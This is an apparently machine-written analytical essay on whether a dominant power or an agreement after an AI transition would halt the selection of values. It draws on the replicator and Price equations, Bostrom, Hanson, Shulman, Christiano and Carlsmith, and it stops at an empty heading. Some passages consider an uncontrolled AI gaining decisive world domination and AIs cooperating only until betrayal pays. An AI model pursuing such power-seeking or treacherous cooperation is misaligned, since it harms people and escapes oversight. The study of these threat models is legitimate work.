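# Whether a Dominant Power or an Early Agreement Would Halt the Selection of Values After an AI Transition

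## What does selection on values need, and what would stop it?

Value selection is a shift in power toward certain values, which happens when some holders of power grow faster than others because of what they value. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, and writers on the future of artificial intelligence use it to ask how a long period of competition would affect the things people care about. They are concerned with the AI transition, the period in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes to do most economic, scientific and military work. AGI here means AI that can do almost all human work at least as well, or as cheaply, as people can. If many powers keep competing after the transition, the values that prevail may simply be the ones that helped their holders grow. If one power wins outright, or the powers reach a binding agreement, selection might stop, and the values of the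 winner or the signatories could then determine much of what follows.

Suppose three powers come out of the AI transition with AI workforces of about equal skill. One spends much of its income on the comfort of its citizens. Another spends heavily on a religious project. The third has little use for income except to build more factories, computers and AI workers. Nobody attacks anybody. The third power reinvests more, so its economy grows slightly faster every year, and eventually it holds most of the world's resources.

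Rivalry between powers with different values is a fairly common starting point for accounts of selection on values. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, examines how AGI would shape competition between the United States and China. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, expects the ethical character of AI to be a by-product of that rivalry. AGI adds a separation between work and the values that direct it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), gives the example of a parent who hires a guard to protect the children, so that the guard's labour serves the parent's values. Carlsmith thinks biological humans will be hopeless competitors as workers once AGI matures, but human values could still direct the AIs that do the work. The harder problem, on his account, is that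 some values may put their holders at a disadvantage even when everyone's workers are equally good.

### Variation, inheritance and unequal growth

The standard statement of what selection requires comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), who reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection*. Individuals differ in their traits, those with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three hold, the population will change.

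Little of this is specific to biology. Lewontin pointed out that the resemblance between parent and offspring could come from genes or culture, and that the principles apply to molecules, organisms, populations or whole ecosystems. They also apply without scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. So peace and abundance would not protect the slower-growing of the three powers above from becoming a smaller share of the total.

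Applied to values, Lewontin's conditions for selection are that powers want different things, that what they want affects how fast their resources grow, and that a power's values next year resemble its values this year. Hendrycks (2023) applied the conditions to AI agents earlier, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, and noted that the third condition, inheritance, requires similarity between one version and the next but not reproduction. A state or an AI system that persists with its aims roughly intact therefore satisfies it.

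AGI would probably strengthen inheritance. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI will make it feasible to preserve very detailed specifications of values far into the future, without loss, and to build institutions that faithfully pursue them. People usually discuss this as a way for a victor to make its values permanent. Under open competition, however, more faithful inheritance would also aid selection, because a small growth advantage can accumulate for longer before the values behind it change.

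### How fast shares would shift

The replicator equation describes the process:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of all resources that value type i holds, from 0 to 1, and dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes. The type's resources grow at rate rᵢ, and r̄ is the average growth rate of all the types, weighted by their shares. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, derive the equation by letting each type's absolute holdings grow at their own rate, dividing by the total to get shares, and differentiating. The average appears because the total is also growing.

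A type gains share when it grows faster than average, and it can lose share even while getting richer every year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore distinguishes two senses of being outcompeted in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In the first, a way of life runs out of resources and dies out. In the second, it survives, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but makes up a steadily smaller fraction of the world. Bostrom counts the second as a disaster too, because the faster growers take resources that others might have put to better use.

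If two value types grow at constant annual rates r₁ and r₂, the ratio of their shares changes by a factor of e^((r₁ − r₂)t) over t years. A faster-growing type that starts with 1% of resources, against a rival with 99%, reaches half when this ratio has risen from 1/99 to 1. That takes ln 99, or about 4.595, divided by the gap in growth rates, which is about 460 years for a gap of one percentage point a year and about 46 years for a gap of ten points.

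| Share reached, starting from 1% | Gap of 1 point a year | Gap of 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 240 years | 24 years |
| 50% | 460 years | 46 years |
| 90% | 679 years | 68 years |
| 99% | 919 years | 92 years |

The overall pace of growth doesn't affect the crossing time. For the same gap, it is the same in a world economy growing at 3% a year as in one growing at 30%, although a ten-point gap is easier to imagine in theKfaster economy. Starting out rare also does little to stop a type that grows faster than the rest. With a one-point advantage, a type that starts with a millionth of all resources needs about 1,380 years to reach half, only three times as long as one that starts with a hundredth.

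The weight these figures deserve depends mostly on whether a gap could last. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a reason to think it often does not. He observes that technology has lately changed so quickly that practices suited to one level of it have had no time to spread before the next level arrived. He expects selection to have more effect if technological change slows down. On this view, a one-point gap that must last 460 years looks fragile, much more so than a ten-point gap that must last 46.

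The equation with fixed rates also assumes that a power's growth does not depend on its own size or on other powers. Bratus and colleagues analyze two cases where it does. In the first, each type's growth rate rises in proportion to its own share, and the winner is the type with the largest product of growth coefficient and starting share. A type with a coefficient 10% better than its single rival's would need to start with about 48% of resources to win; if it started with 1%, it would vanish. So if size brings growth, a head start can matter more than having the more growth-friendly values. In the second case, each type's growth depends on the size of another type, in a closed loop, and no type disappears. It is hard to say whether trade would tie AI-run economies together that tightly.

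Luck matters more when there are fewer competitors. *Population Genetics and Evolution* (Krug 2018) describes a model with a fixed number of individuals, in which one reproduces and one dies at each step, and fitter types are more likely to reproduce. Suppose a type has a 1% advantage per generation and starts as 1% of the population. By the model's formula, it takes over about 63% of the time if it starts as 100 individuals out of 10,000, but less than 2% of the time if it starts as one individual out of 100, which is hardly better than the 1% expected from pure chance. States do not die and get replaced this way, so these numbers do not apply to them. Still, it seems that in a world of a few large powers, accident would determine much of what is put down to selection in the smooth equation.

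### Separating selection from other change

Shares are only part of the story, since a power can also change its mind. The Price equation, which the American researcher George Price published in 1970, covers both:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Let z be a measurable feature of a power's values, such as the fraction of income it puts into expansion. Let z̄ be the average of z across all powers, weighted by their resources, and Δz̄ the change in that average over some period. A power's resources multiply by a factor w over that period, and w̄ is the average factor. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of growth and values, which is positive when powers with high z grow faster. In the last term, E(w Δz), Δz is the change in a single power's values and E is the average over all powers, so the term gives more weight to changes in the powers that grew more.

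Suppose two powers are equal in size, and the first puts 80% of its income into expansion while the second puts in 40%, so the average is 60%. Over a few decades the first triples its resources and the second doubles its own. The first now holds 60% of the total, and if neither had changed its habits, the average would have risen to 64%. But if the first power's new leaders are a little less keen on expansion and put only 70% of income into it, the average falls to 58%. Selection raised the average by four points, but the change within the first power lowered it by six.

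The Price equation predicts nothing. Nettle (2020) says in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that it is a tautology that rewrites a change that has already happened as a sum of two parts, and that it is useful for showing which part produced the change. The replicator equation is a special case. Steven Frank, in *The Price equation program* (2018), treats it as the case where types never change in transmission, so the second term is zero. Values don't have to lie on a numerical scale, which matters because there is no sensible way to average a theocracy and a welfare state. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, derives a version for categories such as colour, in which selection changes the distribution of types and no average is necessary.

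In genetics the second term is usually close to zero, because DNA is copied accurately. Nettle argues that in culture it rarely is. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five in the previous generation. In one run the singers chose their teachers at random, so there was no selection, but they tended to forget the more surprising parts of a song and replace them with something simpler. Songs became steadily more predictable. In another run, singers with complex songs attracted more pupils, so selection favoured complexity, but the songs still became simpler because forgetting outweighed selection. The simulation shows that a population can change a lot without selection, or in the opposite direction to it. Nettle built the forgetting into the model, so the results are not evidence of how strong such effects are among real people, let alone AI systems.

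### Ways to bring selection to an end

The covariance between values and growth is the product of the spread in values, the spread in growth, and the correlation between the two. Selection on values stops if any of these is zero, and bringing each one to zero would take a different political project.

The variation would disappear if every power came to want the same things, whether through conquest, persuasion or a ban on certain kinds of mind. Bostrom considers a version in which people prevent the rise of growth-maximising types, which value expansion and power for their own sake, and he calls it a non-starter. Error-correcting codes could stop accidental changes when digital minds copy themselves, but new aims could still emerge through learning or new combinations of abilities. Some people alive today would also copy themselves without limit if they could, and Bostrom sees no way to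 remove them that is both practical and ethical.

Equalising growth would stop selection even if values still differed. Powers could fix each party's share of resources, cap expansion, or tax fast growers to support slow ones. Growth would also even out if everyone reached the physical limits of what their territory could produce. Krug notes that with constant growth rates, selection ends by itself once the fastest-growing type has taken over and no variance in growth remains. The slower-growing types benefit only if selection stops before then.

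Finally, selection would stop if powers still grew at different rates but for reasons unrelated to their values. This might happen without any policy. The strategy-stealing assumption, which Carlsmith credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that actors with any values can copy the most competitive strategy, so their values put them at no disadvantage. Under this assumption, a utilitarian and a machine that wants only paperclips would gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally did with them. Carlsmith doubts that the assumption always holds. His main counterexample is an actor with what he calls "locust-like" values, which wants to grow and consume as fast as possible and has no later use for what it takes. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An actor with a use for the galaxy could not copy that strategy without giving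 up most of what it wanted to use.

If the link does not break by itself, governments could try to break it by changing which types prosper. Bostrom prefers this remedy, which could include taxing activities that are efficient but worthless in themselves and subsidising ways of life that people value. He would act only against fast-growing types that reduce the room left for the others, because many fast-growing types would be useful.

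Preventing inheritance could also stop selection. If every power's values were reshuffled at random each generation, an advantage in one generation would not carry over to the next, so no advantage would accumulate. It is hard to see who would want this, since a power that feared losing its values to competition would be giving them up itself.

None of these measures stops values from changing. If a treaty holds the two powers in the earlier example to equal growth, so that both double their resources, the selection term is zero. But the first power's new leaders still cut expansion from 80% to 70% of income, so the average still falls from 60% to 55%. This kind of change, which does not come from differences in growth, is value drift. To stop it as well, a society would need something that holds the second Price term near zero, such as the institutions that Forethought describes. Shares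 can also change by chance when nobody has an advantage. In Krug's model, one of two equally fit types eventually takes over, and each type's probability of doing so equals its starting share.

### Selection at the next level up

Bostrom argues that none of these measures would work if a single country adopted it alone. Suppose a country taxes its fastest-growing firms and protects ways of life that its citizens value. Unless the policy happens to maximise the country's total productivity, the country will grow more slowly than rivals without it, and selection will reappear among countries. In the long run, the protective country will become marginal, die out, or give up its policy. Bostrom adds that this could happen soon if the population consists of digital minds that copy themselves quickly, and that a country that foresees the danger may abandon its policy well before any rival overtakes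 it.

The Price equation gives this argument an exact form. Mann shows that when individuals belong to groups, the equation's selection term splits into selection between groups and selection within them. If every group is uniform, the within-group part is zero and all selection takes place between groups. A country with perfect control over its own affairs and no control over its neighbours is in this position. Selection within groups can also oppose selection between them. Lewontin describes a mutant in the fungus *Aspergillus* that outcompetes the normal type inside a mixed cell, but a fungus with only the mutant dies.

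Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could keep evolution under control. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It would have no external competitors, so selection could not work against it for putting other things ahead of growth. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

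Bostrom defines a singleton broadly. His examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a moral code that enough people follow and enforce on one another. A singleton may contain many different people and groups pursuing their own ends. So even if only a singleton can control evolution, a negotiated settlement could still do it, but it would have to be strong enough to act as one agency on the questions that matter and to survive challenges from within.

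The argument also depends on the premise, which Bostrom states openly, that protecting what people value slows growth. To the extent that the strategy-stealing assumption is true, the slowdown is small, because a country could match its rivals' rate of investment now and spend the proceeds on what it values later. His worst scenarios, in which competition eliminates consciousness or everything enjoyable, could happen only if the slowdown were large and lasting.

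### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi asks a wider question about what he calls an "evolutionary future", in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The result may be good or bad. He excludes compromises, because he counts a bargain between the leading actors as a chosen outcome even if it satisfies none of them fully.

Assadi's main historical case is the spread of farming. Farming produced more food from a given area of land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies supported larger populations and tended to win when they fought foragers over land. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died, or took up farming, until nearly everyone lived by it. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and Assadi thinks most people would have refused the change if someone had been able to offer them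 the choice. No one could, because Stone Age societies had no way to coordinate across the world.

Selection accounts for only part of this case. When farmers displaced foragers, one way of life grew at the expense of another, which is selection. But some foragers took up farming to avoid being displaced. That change happened within a society, so it belongs in the second term of the Price equation, even though competition caused it. Assadi's concept covers both kinds of change, along with large side effects that no one intended. Ending value selection in the strict sense would therefore remove only some of what worries him.

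Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. First, a world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that people do not want. Second, strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same among separate states. His small-scale example is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, which in the 1970s divided its waters into numbered spots, assigned them by lot, rotated the boats daily, and left enforcement to the fishers. Third, a strong defensive advantage could let each local authority ignore its competitors, because none of them could take what it had. Assadi finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of these conditions, and he uses this to put a lower bound on the probability of such a future. None of the three is sufficient to prevent it. A world government, for example, might decline to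 use its power, or might fall apart after a million years and leave most of the future to its competing successors.

The first two conditions fit Bostrom's idea of a singleton, at least if the coordination is stable enough, but the third does not. A power with perfect defences can keep what it has and live as it likes, so it is not outcompeted in Bostrom's first sense. It may still be outcompeted in his second sense. While there is unclaimed territory, in space if not on Earth, faster-growing powers can keep expanding, and the defended power's share will shrink as the replicator equation describes.

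## Would continued competition favour some values over others?

A well-defended power loses share only while others grow faster, and the replicator equation does not specify how much of that faster growth is due to their values. If values make almost no difference to growth, a singleton or a treaty that ended open competition would have little selection to halt. Estimates of the difference vary enormously, and much of the disagreement is about whether a power can postpone pursuing what it values until it has finished growing.

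### Minds that compete away what they value

Bostrom describes two scenarios in which competition keeps producing complex and intelligent organisations but removes what people value in them. The first begins with mind uploading, which means running a human mind as software. Some people upload themselves and make many copies. Engineers later learn to separate a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different minds. An upload that uses arithmetic only for its accounts can then buy that service from a specialist, and it can buy language the same way. Eventually it can hire an executive module that scans its goals and manages its affairs. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves are less efficient, so they lose ground to those that outsource.

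Bostrom sees no compelling reason to expect the process to stop at units about as complex as a human mind, though it might if modules work well only alongside others built to fit them. The resulting economy could be far richer than today's and contain no one conscious. It would consist of entities like corporations and states but with no people in them, and most people value corporations and states only for the sake of the people in them.

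In the second scenario the workers are still conscious, but the way of life that spreads fastest is non-stop, repetitive labour, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Jokes, games and friendship take time away from work, and workers who like them die out.

Both scenarios seem strange partly because people today rarely try to have as many descendants as they can. A man who did would donate constantly to sperm banks, and hardly anyone does. Bostrom argues that this lack of interest, together with slow human reproduction, has let economies grow faster than populations for the last two centuries, and that rising incomes depend on this faster growth. A population of uploads could double in days, which no economy could match, so without limits on copying, average income would fall close to subsistence.

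People also dance and write poetry, which may serve as hard-to-fake signals of health, wit or wealth. If such signals stayed useful, competition would preserve some of what people enjoy. Bostrom doubts that it would preserve much. A lot of display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need to do because they would reproduce by copying. An auditor who can inspect a mind directly could prove its abilities with less effort than writing a poem takes. Some displays also have no value in themselves, as when rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed accumulated wealth in public.

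Bostrom says there is no strong reason for or against assuming that the future will reward such agents, and he doesn't claim that either scenario will happen. He also considers an economist's reply that people already invest now to consume later, and nobody sees a special need to tax investment to protect consumption. An upload that loves music could likewise work without pause for a while and then retire to a concert hall. Bostrom thinks this could go wrong in several ways. The most productive agents might become strong enough to rob the rest. The music lovers might lose their taste for music before they retire, or leave successors who lack it. And if everyone benefits from the survival of enjoyable lives whether or not they help to secure it, each may leave that task to others.

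### The race to unclaimed stars

Postponement looks hardest where the first to arrive keep what they find. The economist Robin Hanson modelled such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), partly to ask whether an alien civilisation could have swept through our region of space and left it looking empty. In his model, colonists send "seeds" to other star systems, and each seed that lands grows into a colony that later launches its own. Colonies have different values and are free to act on them, and nobody enforces property rights in systems that no one has reached.

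The expected number of a colony's seeds that survive the journey is

G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the colony's resources after it has grown for some time, less the fixed cost of a launch site, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. Colonists choose how long to wait before launching, how far and fast the seeds travel, and how well to protect them. If colonies at the front could more than replace themselves, with G above 1, some of their descendants could launch a little earlier, accept fewer arrivals and pull ahead to become the new front. So a stable front moves at the highest speed that keeps G at 1, and on average only one of each colony's seeds survives. The waste could be huge. By Hanson's calculation, a colony at the front would give up a trillion plain seeds for a million that are twice as good at getting through dust and radiation.

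Colonists who stop to build something fall behind, so the front eventually consists of those who value whatever keeps them there, even if nobody valued speed at the start. Colonists who fall behind by accident but keep their ancestors' preferences hurry after the front instead of settling. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

The trunks matter because later colonists with other tastes could use them. Hanson says that neglecting slower waves is perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. A second wave from the same origin at 79% of the speed of the first would still cover about half the volume. He also leaves out coordination among colonies and assumes that technology has stopped changing. Most importantly, he assumes that the wave has travelled long enough for selection to take effect, so the model doesn't show how large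 an advantage the pure expanders start with.

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote Forethought's work on lock-in, tried to estimate that advantage in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians should behave almost exactly like Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then start creating happy lives.

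This plan would slow the probes, because they must also carry instructions for what to do afterwards. But a probe that can cross space and build copies of itself already needs an AI, star maps and a technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman supposed that the extra instructions, which could simply tell the probe to obey later orders, might add a billionth to this. Engines, fuel and shielding would weigh far more than data storage, so he put the loss of speed at about a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind while the Locusts travelled ten billion light-years.

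Because space is expanding, probes could reach only galaxies within a few billion light-years. Over such distances, Shulman expected chance to matter more than a speed handicap of one part in a trillion, because stars are unevenly spaced and meteorites would destroy some probes. In an infinite universe, even that handicap would be decisive, since the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. Like Bostrom, Shulman expected error correction to deal with copying mistakes.

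Finally, he argues that dismantling a solar system to send a few more probes to the front is most useful early on, when one extra colony can have many descendants. The Eudaimonians would do it then too, since it increases the resources they can eventually use. The gain shrinks as the universe fills up, so they would stop well before the end, and they would have no reason to dismantle the last systems they reach.

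Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the trillionth. A slower civilisation that travels at close to the speed of light would reach a galaxy ten billion light-years away with the following delay:

| Loss of speed | Delay on arrival |
|---|---|
| 1 part in a trillion | about 4 days |
| 1 part in a billion | 10 years |
| 1 part in a million | 10,000 years |
| 1 part in 100 | 100 million years |

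Launching one week earlier would more than cancel the first delay, but no plausible head start would cancel the last, in the row for Carlsmith's locust, which burns a galaxy to gain about 1% in speed. Carlsmith offers the 1% figure only as an illustration and says he is no expert on the physics. Shulman's figure is also a rough guess, and it covers only the weight of the instructions. Hanson, responding to Shulman, accepted that patient colonists could keep a large fraction of whatever nobody had burned, but added that competing so hard for so long takes a lot of foresight and self-control. It may be easier to program these traits into a probe than to find them in a person.

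### Copying a competitor's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) gave the same idea a more general form. He assumed that whatever an AI with alien aims might do to shape the distant future, a group of humans of about the same size could do something similar and gain about as much flexible influence, meaning power that they could later use for any purpose. The name comes from game theory, where the second player cannot have a sure way to win any game in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first could make any move, then follow the same method as though playing second, and both would win, which is impossible. Christiano's version is much looser than a proof and treats the contest for the future as roughly symmetric.

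Christiano assumed it for the sake of argument, and in the discussion that followed, the researcher Wei Dai pressed him on where it might fail. People may care less about the distant future than their AI competitors do, and so invest less in it. Christiano treated this as a one-time advantage for the AIs that leaves the basic dynamics unchanged. Wei Dai answered that a one-time loss could still mean losing much of what the future might contain. He also pointed out that people can't copy a plan too subtle for them to understand, and that an AI that defers to its user's mistakes will repeat them. Christiano replied that the user would leave the details to the AI and give only a broad instruction, such as to acquire influence and keep it under the user's control. But he also worried that people would hand resources to a badly aimed AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

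These are mostly failures of judgement. They would shift power toward actors who make fewer mistakes, who may not be the ones with the most growth-friendly values. Competition would select for values only if some values put even competent actors at a disadvantage.

### Handicaps that remain

Carlsmith thinks people often confuse such handicaps with negative-sum dynamics, his term for competition that leaves every party worse off than some available alternative. In an arms race, for example, both sides would prefer to keep small arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere. Because no party benefits from the waste, credible commitments could end it, and Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many such races. A real failure of strategy-stealing is harder to remove because at least one party gains from the competition and does not want to stop.

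Suppose two civilisations race across a hundred galaxies. Each takes fifty and burns half of them for speed. If one wants happy lives and the other wants paperclips, an agreement to slow down and burn nothing doubles what each can use, from 25 galaxies to 50. An actor with growth-maximising values cares instead about how many galaxies it reaches and how soon. The agreement would give it the same fifty galaxies later, and it would value the ones it saved only as fuel. Its rivals couldn't persuade it to slow down by offering resources, because it would use them to expand further. It might sign a peace treaty if war was slowing it down, but it would refuse the limit on growth that would end the selection of values.

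Pure expanders are the extreme case, but Carlsmith also lists more ordinary ways that an actor's values could put it at a disadvantage. Some actors refuse to lie, steal or break promises, while their competitors may be willing to. The most effective strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which are drawbacks only to those who object to them. Liberal democracies have done well for about a century, but Carlsmith considers that a small sample of the possible political systems. An actor that wants to protect biological humans has a weak point that its enemies can attack. An actor that doesn't mind if its successors want different things doesn't have to spend resources controlling them. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion than others. An actor that never stops to reflect may move faster than one that does, even if it would regret the result on reflection.

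In 2023 the researcher Jim Buhler developed the point about suffering. He compared two groups of colonists who value pleasure. The first also wants to prevent suffering, and the second is indifferent to it. If the first group expanded at full speed, it would cause x units of suffering for every ten units of value it created. Buhler calls the ratio x/10 the group's disvalue penalty. The second group's penalty is zero, so it can expand without hesitation while the first has to slow down and take care.

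Shulman's plan of growing first is less useful here, because nobody can prevent suffering after it has happened. Buhler's examples include wars with other civilisations, and simulated minds that suffer while doing useful work for the colonisers. The concerned colonists also have more to lose if their values drift or someone tampers with them, so they would devote more resources to precautions. Buhler does not expect them to do better by joining the other group and urging caution, since they would slow the group down and it would gradually push them out.

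Buhler makes a narrower claim than Bostrom. In his argument, competition disadvantages only concern about suffering, and he says he is deeply uncertain how much this effect matters compared with others. If probes consist mostly of fuel and machinery, they have little room for minds that could suffer, so concern about suffering may be only a small disadvantage during the race itself. The threat of war seems to be the stronger part of his case, because an actor that dreads war must prepare for a rival before meeting it.

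Carlsmith admits that his argument is slightly unfair to the strategy-stealing assumption, because he gets to choose the opponent. Some possible set of values probably has an advantage over good ones, but the worst opponents may never appear. When a listener objected that there are no locusts now, he answered that there is still a gradient toward them. An actor that starts to value power for its own sake may gain a small edge, and selection can then favour those who value it a little more.

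### Does competition preserve variety?

Carlsmith also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and competitors may beat one another in a circle. In a December 2025 talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) makes a more hopeful argument from a similar observation. Plankton are very diverse, even though they compete fiercely for light in water that is much the same everywhere. If harsh competition always produced one best design, a single kind of plankton would have replaced the rest long ago.

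Millidge explains this partly by limited energy. An organism that puts more energy into one ability has less for others, so specialising is an advantage, and each new species creates opportunities for more. He also points to frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. When one species spreads, others gain by evolving ways to exploit or resist it, and its advantage shrinks. He likens this to a political coalition that forms against whoever is winning.

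A small change to the replicator equation shows the effect this could have. Suppose there are two types of value, and one gives its holders a growth advantage of one percentage point a year when both types have equal shares of resources. Suppose also that each type's growth rate falls steadily as its own share rises, by four points in all between 0% and 100%. The favoured type then stops gaining at 62.5% of resources, where both types grow at the same rate. It would take over completely only if its advantage were at least four points. It is unclear whether AI powers would face anything like this, since the advantages of size may outweigh their rivals' countermeasures.

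Variety alone would be little comfort, because many different ways of growing might include none that people care about. But Millidge also argues that competition produced human beings and rewarded cooperation, because groups that cooperate defeat individuals who don't. He traces friendship and love to the benefits of having allies, and anger to the need to punish cheats. He suggests that societies of AIs might develop similar values in a similar way.

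Millidge says this would require agents to have roughly equal power, gain from dealing with each other, remember past behaviour and communicate well. Cheating must be possible, or there would be no need for values that guard against it. Agents must also be too limited to calculate the best moment for betrayal in every case, because moral rules such as not stealing are, in his view, shortcuts for that calculation. He accepts that AIs might fail several of these conditions, since they might differ hugely in power, merge, read each other's minds or do the calculation.

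Several readers thought he had described the wrong thing. One distinguished caring about a friend from finding friendship useful. This reader argued that people quickly drop a habit when it stops being useful, and that an AI that cooperates only for advantage would likewise turn on its allies once the advantage was gone. AIs able to copy themselves onto every new chip they acquire would also, in this reader's view, have less use for allies. Another compared AI coalitions to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, and said that a world of nothing but corporations would be dead. A third pointed to how humans have treated other species.

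Millidge conceded much of this in what appears to be his own reply. He said that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but doesn't do so reliably. He still thought cooperation was likely, though it might leave humans out. His argument therefore makes a complete takeover by one type less certain, but it gives much weaker grounds for expecting the survivors to include anything people would want to preserve.

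### When halting selection would make a large difference

Halting selection would change a great deal if a power's values slow it significantly during the race for territory. Losing a trillionth of a probe's speed would matter little, but keeping promises to treacherous rivals or defending a fragile population could slow a power far more. It can't make up the loss later if a rival has already taken the territory.

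The need to keep successors loyal may be the most important competitive disadvantage. Millidge notes that a probe sent to a galaxy billions of light-years away could exchange only a few thoughts with home, and that a sender who expected the probe's aims to diverge might not launch it. A sender that did not care what the probe later valued would launch it anyway, and so would expand faster.

Growth-maximising values must also be present among the competitors or arise later, and competition must last long enough for their advantage to accumulate. The fast growers must also gain by taking resources that others could have used, such as unclaimed galaxies, and not just by creating new wealth.

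The resulting world would also have to be a bad one, and Carlsmith warns against assuming that it would be. Locusts would need intelligence to build spaceships, and if any mind that can model itself is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. Pleasure and kindness to the weak seem less likely to survive. He finds it plausible that unconstrained competition would end very badly, so he favours restraining at least locust-like values, despite the dangers of giving anyone the power to do so.

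If the strategy-stealing assumption is roughly true, each set of values would keep about the share of power it started with, whether or not the competition ended. The distribution of power at the end of the AI transition would then matter much more than any later selection. Competition might still waste a large part of all resources on weapons and speed, so every party would have a reason to want an agreement to stop.

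## Could one actor get far enough ahead to end the competition?

Open competition would end most simply if one actor won it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The holder could be a state, a company, an alliance or an AI system that no human controls.

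A leading power could end selection without conquering everyone else. It could leave other governments in charge of their own land, laws and taxes, provided it could limit their growth and stop new competitors from arising. It might do this by controlling access to space, for instance, or the supply of advanced chips. But a lead alone isn't enough, because even a large one eventually disappears if a rival keeps growing faster.

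In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that a global hegemon will arise in the decades after AGI. The hegemon could be a single dominant military power, a dominant coalition or a world government. It would no longer have to worry about outsiders upsetting its plans, though it might still face rivals at home.

### From a lead in time to a lead in power

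Suppose two powers follow the same path of growth, but one started six months earlier. If output doubles every year, the leader always produces about 1.4 times (2 to the power of one half) as much as the follower, even as the absolute gap widens. The leader is unlikely to dominate the world with an advantage of that size.

AGI might change this, because an economy of AIs and robots can turn extra income into extra workers, who then produce more income to invest. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), argues that this loop would make the growth rate itself rise over time, although he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. A simple formula with a rising growth rate is

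Y = 1/(T − t)

where Y is output in arbitrary units, t is the time in years, and T is the date at which the formula gives infinite output. The growth rate at any moment is also 1/(T − t), so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. If the leader has s years to go before it reaches T, a follower that is L years behind has s + L years to go. The leader's output is therefore larger by a factor of

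(s + L)/s = 1 + L/s

The lead in time stays the same, but the ratio grows without limit as s shrinks.

| Leader's time left before T | Ratio with a six-month lead | Ratio with a two-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 years | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 years | 6 | 1.4 |
| 0.05 years | 11 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 years | 51 | 4.8 |

*The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, a post about economies that adopt AI late, compares this to cyclists on a downhill stretch of the Tour de France. As the riders speed up, the distance between them grows even if the gap in time stays fixed and everyone pedals equally hard.

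A leader 0.05 years (about 18 days) from T would have to double its output in the next nine days. Davidson gives a less extreme example. A country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If both economies later double every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower, or more than 99% of their combined output.

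No real economy would reach T, because factories and power stations take time to build, experiments take time to run, and any territory has a limited supply of energy and materials. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine arguments against very rapid growth and concludes that most are unlikely to be decisive. It considers such growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but advises against high confidence, partly because nobody knows how strict regulation will be or how much physical bottlenecks will slow growth.

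These limits would also make the leader's advantage temporary. Suppose output can't grow past the level the leader reaches 0.05 years before T. At that moment the follower has one eleventh of the leader's output, but keeps growing and reaches the same ceiling six months later. The leader has at least five times the follower's output for only about four and a half months. It would have to use that time to disarm the follower, bind it to limits, or take something the follower could not get back.

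Davidson suggests that the leader could take resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest of the solar system would control almost all of its resources. A country that produced 90% of world output and claimed 90% of space resources would keep its 90% share after other countries had caught up in technology. It is less clear whether a country with 60% of output could claim much more than 60% of space resources. Other countries might anticipate this and resist, unless the first to arrive had a large advantage.

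### How large the leads are in late 2026

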